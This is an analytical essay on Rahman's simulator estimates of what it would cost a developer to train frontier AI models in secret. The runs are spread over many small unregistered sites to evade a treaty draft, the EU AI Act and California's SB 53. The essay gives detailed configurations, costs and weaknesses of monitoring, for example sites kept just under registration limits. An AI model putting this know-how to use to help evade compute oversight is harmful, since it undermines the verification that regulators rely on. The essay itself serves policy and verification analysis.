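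But this match also suggests that Rahman counts some waste twice. The factor η already discounts 63% of the work done at the 34 sites, yet χ is 0.63 only if the model learns from all 28 trillion tokens. If the wasted work is instead treated as text the model never saw, the model has effectively trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The formula then gives a χ of about 0.86, and quality-adjusted compute rises from 6.4 × 10^24 to 8.5 × 10^24. For the 10^26 run, it rises from 2.1 × 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^25.

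Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters in three ways. Their fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave 20. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy mainly to a fitting program that had stopped too early, and their corrected fit also gives about 20. If 70 were right, the 34-site run would be overtrained by a factor of 2.5 instead of nearly nine.

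*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis and found that its advice held up. However, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions significantly. Rahman accepts that χ could be too high or too low at scales beyond the experiments.

### Why developers overtrain on purpose

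A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio does not account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards. Many developers train on far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that takes less compute to run. Rahman concedes that χ is therefore too pessimistic for modest overtraining. Using a model over its lifetime generally takes within a factor of ten of the compute used to train it, so the compute saved in use can outweigh the extra compute used in training.

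In the 34-site run, the 160-billion-parameter model would have to produce about 20 trillion tokens before its savings in use made up for its extra training compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this model needs 40% as many as the balanced model of 400 billion parameters. Training it took about 10^25 more operations than training the balanced model would, leaving aside the losses from averaging. Producing the 20 trillion tokens would take about a quarter as much compute as training the smaller model.

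An evader who runs many copies of the model day and night could reach the break-even point, and a small model is also better suited to running on the same small sites. For the 10^26 run, however, the break-even point is near 180 trillion tokens. That is a lot for a developer who cannot openly sell access, so most of the penalty remains at that scale.

### Whether there is enough text

Rahman assumes that the evader has enough good text to train at 10^26 FLOP and beyond without repeating any, and names this as one of three assumptions that favour the evader. The paper puts the requirement at "tens of trillions of unique tokens". By the arithmetic above, the 10^25 run needs that many, but the 10^26 run needs about 235 trillion. Rahman's phrase may come from dividing the local-equivalent compute by 6 × N, which gives 93 trillion. But Rahman's table lists the 10^26 run as overtrained by a factor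 of 51, and only the 235 trillion figure is consistent with the table's other ratios.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that there are about 300 trillion usable tokens of public human text. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and already allows for training on the same text several times. A 10^26 run would use up most of the central estimate. The stock has probably changed little since 2024, as Villalobos and colleagues expect it to grow by at most 10% a year.

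An evader would also struggle to collect the 28 trillion tokens that the 10^25 run needs. The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages behind most open datasets, has about 130 trillion, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that only 10% to 40% of web text is usable after deduplication. Common Crawl would therefore yield between 13 and 52 trillion usable tokens, which is probably enough for the run.

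Repeating text makes the limit less strict. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeating text, or adding computer code, compensated for having up to 75% less text. On that basis, roughly 60 trillion different tokens could be enough for the 10^26 run, which is still more than Common Crawl is likely to yield. The evader would need a collection closer in size to a search engine's index, or would have to accept a worse model. Rahman expects the loss of quality to be moderate, but the simulator does not account for it.

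### Dividing one model across several sites

The evader can avoid overtraining by giving each site only part of the model. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds a group of consecutive layers. The first site runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the next site. After the batch reaches the last site, the gradients used to correct the model travel back through the sites in reverse order. Two or more sites together hold one replica, so their combined memory limits its size.

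Later sites are idle until the first activations arrive, and earlier ones run out of work at the end of a batch. Engineers call this idle time the bubble. They shrink it by splitting the batch into small pieces so that all sites can work at once, although a site's memory limits how many pieces it can handle.

Slow connections cause further waiting, but less of it in larger models. Doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples its computing per token but only doubles the number of activations it sends. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues measured the effect in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), using 12 servers that each held one layer on one chip and exchanged data at 500 megabits a second. The chips were busy 18% of the time with the layers of a small model and 82% with layers as wide as those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. With a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, the figure for the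 GPT-3-width layers was 60%.

These figures come from V100s, which are much slower than H100s, and faster chips spend a larger share of their time waiting for data. In another test by Ryabinin and colleagues, a pipeline of slower T4s reached 92% of the speed it would have had with perfect connections, while a pipeline of faster A100s reached 66%. A site in Rahman's scenario has 16 far faster chips and a connection of only 100 megabits a second. But it would hold dozens of layers, so it would compute for longer between transfers.

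Compression reduces waiting but makes the activations less accurate, and the error builds up at every boundary between sites. The fourth efficiency factor in Rahman's simulator, η_act, represents this loss. Under conservative assumptions, a model split across eight sites keeps 56% of its efficiency, which would cut the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site run by 49% compared with Rahman's best guess.

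There is little evidence on compression. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis, a start-up, compressed activations by up to a factor of 100, but in models of only about 8 billion parameters. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the developers of a system called DiLoCoX as saying it can pretrain a 107-billion-parameter model across clusters linked at one gigabit a second. Rahman assumes a connection one-tenth as fast.

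Rahman's largest runs use only two sites per replica. The 10^26 run groups 4,706 sites into 2,353 pairs. Pairing raises the model size from 91 to 180 billion parameters, but the model is still severely overtrained. A balanced model would need several times as many sites per replica, with another round of compression at each boundary.

### A registration limit on memory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works and whose researchers wrote the treaty draft, has since changed the draft's definition of a cluster. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), owners would also have to register any group of chips with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An unregistered site could then hold 16 A100s instead of 50, or eight GH200s instead of 16, and the largest model on one site would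 fall from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion.

The limit would add little paperwork for anyone else. Rahman notes that a standard eight-chip server has 640 GB of memory, research workstations have less, and film-rendering machines have a different kind of memory.

In both MIRI's post and Rahman's paper, the evader would need about five times as many sites, but the cost estimates differ. In the post, from April 2026, the change "nearly" doubles the cost of training frontier-scale models in secret. In the paper, from May, it raises the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by roughly 50%. The 50% figure is safer because the post summarised then-unpublished research and gave no model size for its estimate.

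The amendment would affect only the middle of Rahman's range, because the cheapest runs at both 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use sites of 16 H100s, which have exactly 1,280 GB of memory. Faster connections would also weaken the amendment. At 300 megabits a second, the cheapest run with 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute uses 23 such sites, although it trains a model with only 91 billion parameters and its quality-adjusted compute is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The new limit would not affect the two-site run that breaks the treaty draft's ban.

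## Slow connections and long training runs

Most of Rahman's runs assume a connection of 100 megabits a second (Mbps) and last 740 days, about two years. A developer evading oversight has to buy more hardware if it has a much slower connection or needs to finish sooner, and either constraint can raise the cost more than tenfold.

### When chips wait for data

A site that exchanges updates while it trains never has to wait for data as long as

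H × time per step ≥ (update size ÷ upload speed) + (update size ÷ download speed)

When this holds, computation limits the speed of the run, and a faster connection would not shorten the round. Otherwise, communication is the limit, and the chips sit idle for part of every round.

Ordinary data-parallel training is far too slow on a home connection. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at 60 Mbps would take 5,000 years, because each exchange would take about eight days and the run would need some 235,000 of them.

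Rahman's 34-site run passes the test because its sites exchange less data and do so less often. At 32 bits per parameter, an update to its 160-billion-parameter model is 5.1 trillion bits, which 150-fold compression reduces to 34 billion. Sending this at 100 Mbps takes nearly six minutes, and receiving an average of the same size takes about as long. Both transfers would fit within 19 training steps of about 36 seconds each. Rahman's simulator seems to pick roughly the smallest number of steps between exchanges (H) that keeps the chips busy, since H falls from 19 to 7 to 2 as the connection speed rises from 100 to 300 to 1,000 Mbps.

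Latency, the delay before data arrive, hardly matters here. Rahman assumes 100 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a transfer of several minutes. Latency matters somewhat more when several sites split one model between them in a pipeline.

The table gives Rahman's cheapest hardware for 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute at different connection speeds.

| Connection | Sites | H | η | Hardware cost |
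|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | 4 | 0.42 | $2.79 billion |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | 61 | 0.15 | $119 million |
| Chinese average (207 down, 47 up) | 38 | 25 | 0.33 | $34 million |
| US average (310 down, 57 up) | 34 | 20 | 0.36 | $31 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | 19 | 0.37 | $31 million |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | 7 | 0.54 | $19 million |
| 1 Gbps | 16 | 2 | 0.82 | $13 million |

At a single site, with no efficiency lost to distribution, the same training would take about 12 groups of 16 H100s, or roughly $10 million of hardware at Rahman's prices. The hardware for the hidden run therefore costs about 1.3 times as much at 1 Gbps, three times as much at 100 Mbps and 12 times as much at 30 Mbps.

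At connection speeds down to 30 Mbps, the chips stay busy, but some of the training is wasted because the replicas synchronize less often and the evader needs more of them. At 10 Mbps, the chips sit idle, and each of the 3,082 sites performs only about 1% as many operations as a site with the same chips in the 100 Mbps run.

That jump in cost probably overstates the barrier. Rahman also writes that DiLoCo remains workable on slower connections with stronger compression and a larger H, which is hard to reconcile with a cost of $2.8 billion. The estimate assumes the simulator's standard compression, and nobody has tested how much more compression a large run could tolerate.

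A government could in principle exploit this by capping the bandwidth of private connections. Rahman rates such caps as highly effective against companies and other non-state evaders but rejects them as impractical. The cap would have to be far below current household speeds, because average American speeds are enough for the $31 million run. An evader could place sites among homes, and there are too many broadband customers to audit. Each site also holds hundreds of thousands of dollars of hardware, so a faster connection would add little to its price.

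An evader who can buy faster lines has no reason to accept 100 Mbps. Where gigabit upload speeds are available, most of the threefold hardware cost disappears, although the cheapest gigabit run trains a smaller model with slightly less quality-adjusted compute.

### What an evader gains from patience

Running the same sites for twice as long doubles the amount of training. A developer with one data centre can also run more chips for less time with little loss, since four times as many chips finish the same training in about a quarter of the time. An evader whose chips are dispersed across sites saves less time by adding more, because every added replica makes the averaging less efficient.

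By Rahman's figures, the 34-site run would reach only about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in six months. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time would take four times the throughput, enough to produce 4 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. In the simulator, the cheapest hardware that provides slightly less than this throughput over 100 Mbps connections is 625 sites of older chips, at $441 million. Finishing in six months instead of two years therefore costs about 14 times as much.

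Rahman nevertheless argues that six-month runs would exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins". This is true of the larger configurations under the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 34 sites would pass by a factor of 2.5. But two sites would reach only 3 × 10^23 FLOP in six months, and even 34 sites would fall well short of the European threshold.

A developer evading oversight needs far less hardware and far fewer sites if it accepts a longer training run, but its chips and training methods become outdated during the run.

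### How long a run is worth continuing

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out when obsolescence makes a longer run pointless. They imagine a developer who has to finish by a fixed date and chooses when to buy the hardware and start. Starting earlier leaves more time to train but means forgoing better chips, better methods and perhaps a larger budget.

Let s be the start date and d the deadline, in years. Suppose that hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending grow at steady rates g_H, g_S and g_I, which add up to g. The useful compute by the deadline is then

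useful compute = c × e^(g × s) × (d − s)

where c is a constant. The exponential is how much useful work the developer's budget buys per year of running, and the bracket is the length of the run. Differentiating with respect to s gives

c × e^(g × s) × [g × (d − s) − 1]

This is positive while the run is longer than 1/g, so the developer gains by starting later. It is negative once the run is shorter than that. The best length is

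T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The rates are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors. Something that triples each year has a rate of ln 3, or 1.10.

Rahman applies the formula with two sets of growth rates. The first comes from the current, largely unregulated industry. The second consists of guesses, based on correspondence with Scher and colleagues, about growth under their treaty. The treaty aims to stop progress in chips and algorithms, but Rahman assumes it would only slow it.

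| | Today | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.37× a year, rate 0.315 | 1.06×, rate 0.058 |
| Software | 3×, rate 1.099 | 1.5×, rate 0.405 |
| Spending | 3.5×, rate 1.253 | 1.03×, rate 0.030 |
| Sum of rates | 2.67 | 0.493 |
| Longest sensible run | 0.375 years, or 4.5 months | 2.03 years, or 740 days |

A strict treaty thus makes slow evasion more attractive. By slowing progress in chips and algorithms, it keeps the evader's equipment competitive more than five times as long. The evader can use the extra time to train a better model on the same sites or to use far fewer sites. This effect grows as the treaty slows progress further. If software improved by only 10% a year, with Rahman's other two rates unchanged, the limit would be about five and a half years. The risk of discovery would then be the main reason to finish sooner.

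Software progress may well slow down that much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains in training efficiency to a few changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that is right, a cap on compute also slows software progress, because lawful developers cannot train at the scale where new methods help most. The evidence is weak, though, because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10^23, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. Better training data, which don't necessarily require larger runs, may explain much of the progress instead.

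### The limit with newer growth rates

Rahman's rates for today's industry are already somewhat out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still has training costs growing 3.5-fold a year, but puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year (90% range 1.36 to 1.66) instead of Rahman's 1.37. Epoch AI notes that the hardware gains come in spurts. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

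The new hardware rate shortens the limit only from 4.5 to 4.4 months. Software matters more, and estimates of it differ enormously:

- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into about 2.5-fold a year, giving most weight to the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.
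- Epoch AI's best guess, which includes the training phases after pretraining, is tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold for developers matching a capability that someone else has already reached.

MIRI's measure is the most relevant to an evader who is trying to catch up, but it is also the most extreme.

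Spending growth may not belong in the formula. The growth rate reflects an industry whose budgets more than triple each year, while a hidden developer may have a fixed sum. Even a developer with a growing budget need not wait for the money, because it can add chips during the run. Epoch AI dropped spending from its later estimate for this reason and got 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14. Adding a site midway should be fairly easy in a dispersed run, since participants in Covenant-72B varied from round to round.

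The table uses the new hardware rate. Its last column shows the effect of obsolescence by giving the useful compute of a 740-day run as a share of what the same fixed budget would yield in a run of the best length ending on the same day. For a run of L years, this share is g × L × e^(1 − g × L).

| Software progress a year | Longest run, growing budget | Longest run, fixed budget | Relative yield of a 740-day run |
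|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 4.7 months | 9.1 months | 50% |
| 3× | 4.4 months | 8.0 months | 40% |
| 6× | 3.5 months | 5.5 months | 14% |
| 10× | 3.0 months | 4.4 months | 6% |
| 60× | 2.1 months | 2.7 months | 0.3% |

These limits are slightly too short for a dispersed run. The formula assumes that twice as many chips do twice as much useful work, which is not true of replicas on separate sites, so the developer gains less by waiting for better hardware. Correcting for this lengthens the eight-month limit by less than a month, because most of the benefit of waiting comes from better software.

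### Whether an evader would wait two years

No developer is known to have trained a single model for close to 740 days. Meta's engineers reported on 54 days of training for Llama 3.1. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* examined 95 past runs and found none longer than six months. It also found that developers do not behave as the formula assumes. They used chips that were on average two and a half years old, and those who replied to questions said they gave little thought to delaying a run for better hardware. The study still describes the formula's upper limits as plausible, except for the shortest.

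Some reasons ordinary developers finish early are weaker for an evader. In a comment on that study, an Epoch AI staff member says that companies mainly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. A hidden developer cannot openly release its model. Ordinary developers can also rent out or reuse their chips when a run ends, which makes it cheaper to buy many chips for a short run. Unregistered chips are harder to rent out, so their owner has more reason to keep them training.

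However, progress elsewhere can make the model obsolete before it is finished. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capability index since September 2024. It also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. If both trends continue and an evader starts a two-year run to match today's best closed model, the best open models will reach that level within months and be about 20 points ahead when the run ends. If software progress is sixfold a year, a newcomer could by then match the evader's 10^25 FLOP model with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

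The two-year assumption therefore makes no sense under the rules now in force in Europe and California, which do little to slow the industry. This undermines Rahman's claim that $31 million of hardware is enough to evade the EU AI Act. That figure combines the European threshold with the treaty's limit on unregistered chips and its slow rate of progress. With eight months to train, the evader would need between 101 and 625 sites on 100 Mbps lines. But nobody in Europe has to register chips, so the evader could use one large site.

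A two-year training run is a reasonable assumption under a treaty that most of the world obeys. Lawful models would use at most 10^24 FLOP of training compute, and a model trained in secret with ten times as much could still be well ahead of them when it was finished. The assumption would fail if a country with enough chips stayed outside the treaty and its developers kept publishing open-weight models. The evader's model would then become outdated almost as quickly as it would today.

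## The hardware bill for a hidden run, from small to frontier scale

If a treaty slowed the whole industry, a developer could sensibly spend two years on a hidden run. Rahman's estimates of the hardware cost range from $1.6 million for a run just over the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP to $3.8 billion for a run at 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold. The larger run achieves nearly 80 times as much useful training, but its hardware costs more than 2,300 times as much.

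### Rahman's estimates

Rahman assumes that no site holds more than 16 H100-equivalents, that the sites exchange data at 100 Mbps, and that the run lasts up to 740 days. The regulator looks for the run by monitoring internet traffic, power and water use, satellite images and heat, and by inspecting suspicious buildings. For each training target, the simulator picks the arrangement with the cheapest hardware.

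An H100 chip costs $25,000. Rahman adds 64% for the rest of the server and another 23% for joining servers into a cluster. An installed H100 therefore costs about $50,000, and a site with 16 of them costs about $800,000.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Local-equivalent FLOP | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (treaty draft's ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
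| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 625 | $441 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.32 billion | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | 4,706 | $3.80 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

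The targets are in local-equivalent compute, which does not adjust for overtraining, so a run can reach its target and still produce a worse model than the one the target is named after.

Rahman concludes that a developer could evade the treaty draft for $1.6 million, the EU AI Act for $31 million and California's SB 53 for $3.8 billion. The last figure overstates the hardware needed to reach California's threshold, because legal thresholds count every operation a developer performs, including those that averaging later wastes. The 625-site run, on $441 million of hardware, performs about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, which is already well past that threshold. The $3.8 billion run performs almost exactly as many operations, and the extra $3.4 billion buys 2.6 times as much useful training.

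### The same training in one building

Calculating the concealment ratio requires the price of the same training at a single open site. Chips in a training run reach only part of their advertised speed, and Rahman's totals imply 40%. At that rate, an H100 in its 8-bit mode performs about 5.1 × 10^22 operations in 740 days. Training with 10^25 FLOP in that time would take about 200 chips, or $10 million of hardware, and the cost grows in proportion to the amount of training.

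The hidden run costs more for several reasons, which multiply:

concealment ratio = p ÷ (b × η)

Here p is the price of computing on the evader's chips relative to H100s, b is the share of their potential computing that the chips do despite waiting for data, and η is the share of the work that remains after averaging. Dividing the ratio by χ, the penalty for overtraining, compares the hidden run with an open run that produces an equally good model. The 34-site run uses chips that cost 12% more than H100s for the same speed (p = 1.12) and keeps them fully busy (b = 1). With η at 0.37, its ratio is 1.12 ÷ 0.37, or about 3. Dividing by its χ of 0.63 gives about 5.

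| Useful training | b | η | Ratio for the same useful training | Ratio for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 100% | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3.4 × 10^24 | 100% | 0.60 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10^25 | 100% | 0.37 | 3 | 5 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | 100% | 0.26 | 4 | 12 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 100% | 0.15 | 12 | 37 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 | 7% | 0.42 | 35 | 120 |
| 10^26 | 7% | 0.39 | 38 | 180 |

At the treaty draft's limit, hiding a run adds very little to the hardware bill. For the first run in the table, an open developer would need about 26 H100s, while the evader needs 32, split between two rooms. The difference is roughly $300,000. An organisation that can afford the hardware to break the draft's ban openly can almost certainly afford the extra hardware to hide the run.

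At 10^25 FLOP, the evader needs 544 chips, compared with about 200 for an open developer. Many companies and nearly any government could still afford the evader's $31 million hardware bill.

Which of the last two columns applies depends on the evader's aims. A developer who wants a small model anyway, because small models take less compute to run, loses little from overtraining and faces something near the first ratio. A developer who wants the most capable model the hardware can produce faces the second ratio. That ratio is probably somewhat too high, because Rahman seems to count part of the waste twice. The correction worked out earlier lowers it from 5 to 3.6 at 10^25 FLOP and from 180 to about 100 at 10^26.

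### Why the cost jumps at frontier scale

Hardware costs rise sharply beyond the Llama 3.1 run because the chips in the two largest runs do very little computation. Rahman attributes the rise to efficiency falling when there are many replicas, but in the table, efficiency (η) is higher for those two runs than for the 625-site run.

In 740 days, a site with 16 H100s can perform about 8.1 × 10^23 operations at 40% of advertised speed, so the 4,706 sites could perform 3.8 × 10^27. But a run with 10^26 FLOP of local-equivalent compute and an η of 0.39 performs only 2.5 × 10^26 operations, or 7% of what the chips could do. The run with 2,880 sites also uses 7% of its chips' capacity, while the five smaller runs all use about 100%.

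The most likely cause is how the two largest runs divide the model. In the five smaller runs, each site holds a full replica. In the two largest, two sites share each replica of 180 billion parameters and pass activations between them. A site can send its parameter updates every 19 steps, but it must send activations as they are produced because the second site cannot proceed without them. Low-communication training therefore does little to reduce this traffic.

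For a rough estimate, suppose the model's layers are as wide as those of GPT-3, so that each token produces 12,288 activations at the boundary between the two sites. At 16 bits each, that is about 200,000 bits per token. A busy pair of sites would process about 23,000 tokens a second, so it would have to send about 4,600 megabits a second over a connection that carries 100. Even if the developer compressed the activations to a quarter of their size, the chips could work at only about 9% of full speed. The layer width and the compression are guesses, but 9% is close enough to 7% to suggest that activations are the bottleneck.

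The $3.8 billion estimate depends heavily on the slow connection. If connections 15 times as fast kept the chips busy, about 315 sites could perform the same 2.5 × 10^26 operations, and their hardware would cost about $250 million. The concealment ratio would fall from 38 to 2.5, or from 180 to 12 for an equally good model. This assumes that η stays the same, which is probably pessimistic, since averaging over fewer replicas wastes less. An evader with billions of dollars to spend would surely look for faster connections before buying 4,000 more sites, so a verifier should not treat $3.8 billion as a safe minimum.

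The estimates for the five smaller runs don't have this problem. They depend mainly on how much compute averaging wastes, which is uncertain by less than a factor of 15.

### Comparison with today's frontier

The table in Rahman's paper doesn't support the paper's conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models", even on hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. The run that targets GPT-5 matches that model's estimated training compute of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP only before the adjustment for quality. After the adjustment, that run has 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third as much, and the largest run has 2.1 × 10^25. The latter figure equals Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

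Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about a thousand times as much compute as the largest training runs over the internet. It estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 24 times the quality-adjusted compute of Rahman's largest run (14 times after correcting for double counting). According to Epoch AI, frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, so a 24-fold gap corresponds to two years of growth. The hidden run would take another two years, during which other developers would presumably keep scaling up.

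The gap in hardware is similar. Rahman's 4,706 sites hold about 75,000 H100s. Because these chips are mostly idle and much of their work is lost, they do as much useful training as about 2,000 H100s in one building. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. It could do 10^26 FLOP of training in about a day at the same utilisation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if trends hold, the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years.

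Adding more small sites would not close the gap. Going from 2,880 sites to 4,706 costs $1.5 billion but raises quality-adjusted compute by only 11%, because the model stays at 180 billion parameters and already trains on far more text than is optimal for its size. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model of that size could at best match a balanced run of about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, even with unlimited hardware and text, which is less than a third of the estimate for Grok 4. This ceiling is approximate because the formula comes from much smaller models, but it would have to be too low by more than a factor of three for a hidden run of this type to reach Grok 4. A larger model would have to span more sites and send activations across more slow connections.

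A developer who started now would have better methods than OpenAI had for GPT-4, and could probably train a much better model with the same compute. That doesn't make the claim more plausible, because the frontier companies have the same published methods and unpublished ones of their own. The claim would be more plausible under the treaty draft, which would cap lawful models at 10^24 FLOP, because Rahman's 34-site run would use several times that much. But the paper says "current", and its evidence shows only that hidden runs can exceed the compute thresholds.

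### Larger sites and better methods

The high ratios near the frontier depend on three restrictions applying together: 16 chips per site, ordinary connections and today's distributed training methods. Rahman notes that costs would rise much less steeply if the evader could use larger sites.

If the registration threshold were 256 H100s instead of 16, a site of that size would have 20,480 GB of memory, enough for a full replica of a model with over a trillion parameters. The developer would not have to split a replica between sites, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would no longer require overtraining. By Epoch AI's rule for the losses from averaging, about 13 such sites could do 10^26 FLOP of useful training in 740 days, with about $170 million of hardware. The ratio would be 1.7 instead of 38.

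The sites would still need reasonably good connections. At 100 Mbps, one update to a trillion-parameter model takes about 36 minutes to send even after 150-fold compression, so the sites would have to synchronize rarely. But each site would draw only about a quarter of a megawatt and would hardly show up in satellite images. The 16-chip threshold is therefore the main reason a hidden frontier run is expensive. The ratios at the bottom of the table do not apply where there is no such threshold, as in Europe and California.

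Better training methods would shrink the ratio of the hidden run's cost to the open run's only if they reduced the losses from dispersal. A method that halved the compute needed to train an ordinary model would make both runs cheaper and leave the ratio unchanged. More people could then afford a hidden run, though, which may matter more to a regulator. Better compression of activations would change the ratio most. If it improved as much as compression of parameter updates did with Covenant-72B, that would be about enough to keep the chips in the two largest runs busy.

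Some evidence already suggests that the middle of the table is realistic. Covenant AI's Templar, the largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025, was achieving about 9 × 10^17 operations a second, and Rahman's 34 sites need less than half that rate. Nobody has kept a dispersed run going at such a rate for two years, but a public network has already combined enough computing power over the internet.

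Epoch AI also finds that the largest dispersed runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, or 600,000-fold in total, but considers them unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade because their organisers cannot gather enough chips. Its more hopeful comparisons are with Folding@home, a volunteer project that at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, and the Bitcoin network, which has about $30 billion of equipment. Both grew by letting anyone join. An evader has to own or rent every chip, so the fast growth of public networks is weak evidence of how large a secret one could become.

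### What the hardware bill leaves out

Rahman's totals cover equipment at normal prices. They exclude power, premises, staff, all experiments before the final run, and the premium for chips bought outside reporting channels.

Electricity adds little to the bill. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, the 34 sites would use about 9.7 million kilowatt-hours in 740 days. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $1 million, or 3% of the hardware cost. Electricity for the largest run would cost about $130 million even if its idle chips drew full power, or 3% to 4% of its hardware cost.

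Premises and staff add to the bill, though Rahman doesn't estimate by how much. If, for illustration, renting and maintaining a site costs $100,000 a year, two years would add about $7 million to the 34-site run and about $950 million to the largest. Since every site holds between $700,000 and $900,000 of equipment, this adds between a fifth and a third to the equipment cost at every scale. An open data centre also pays for premises and staff, but it shares one building and one repair crew among all its chips.

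The bill may be too high in one respect. The 23% added for joining servers into a cluster reflects the networking of a large data centre, and a room with two servers needs much less. Avoiding that item altogether would cut the evader's hardware cost by just under a fifth.

The cost of failed attempts is harder to estimate. The estimates assume a single run that works the first time and takes all 740 days. A developer who discovers after six months that the replicas have diverged has lost a quarter of the schedule, and has to finish with a worse model or buy more hardware. If efficiency at 34 sites were also a third lower than Rahman expects, the same equipment would deliver about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP of useful training instead of 10^25, and the developer might not realise this until late in the run.

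Small experiments reduce these risks without raising the concealment ratio. A developer could test data, settings and code on one site, and some of this testing would be legal, since the treaty draft doesn't monitor the smallest training runs. But small experiments can't reveal problems that appear only with dozens of replicas and a very large model, and those are the problems with the least published experience.

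### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

An evader might also want more than a single training run. A government hoping to overtake its rivals would need a research programme, with many experiments and a succession of models. *AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a project of that kind in its scenario. The scenario is the group's recommended course, called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from 2030 to 2040.

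A supplement to the scenario estimates how much computing power China could hide from the United States. Its main result, as quoted by a reader in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, is that a competent diversion effort starting a year before the deal could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later discovery.

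In the branch of the scenario where a hidden project goes ahead, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them devoted to AI research, so the lawful effort has 200 times as much compute for research as the hidden one. The group regards compute as a key driver of progress and therefore expects the hidden project to advance slowly. It worries more about ideas, since a hidden project can read published research but cannot copy chips. The plan therefore lets lawful computing power grow but holds back algorithmic advances, so that as little progress as possible leaks to an evader.

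"Little compute" here means little compared with what everyone else has. At Rahman's prices, 500,000 H100s would cost about $25 billion installed. If they could work together without losses, they would perform 2.5 × 10^28 operations in 740 days, some 50 times the estimate for Grok 4. The project is far larger than anything in Rahman's table, and it belongs to a state that diverts chips on a national scale. One reader objects that 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be ample for superintelligence if a human brain needs only about 10^15 operations a second. The reply is that this supports the plan, because algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to hidden projects.

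The argument for slow progress therefore depends on the lawful world staying far ahead. In the discussion of the scenario, one critic proposes dismantling the chip industry instead, by destroying a large share of existing chips and the machines that make new ones. A scenario author answers that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A but might give it a large one if the chip industry were dismantled. By 2040 the project could have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else made no progress. The author doesn't think the outcome is obvious either way, and the AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions about hidden projects.

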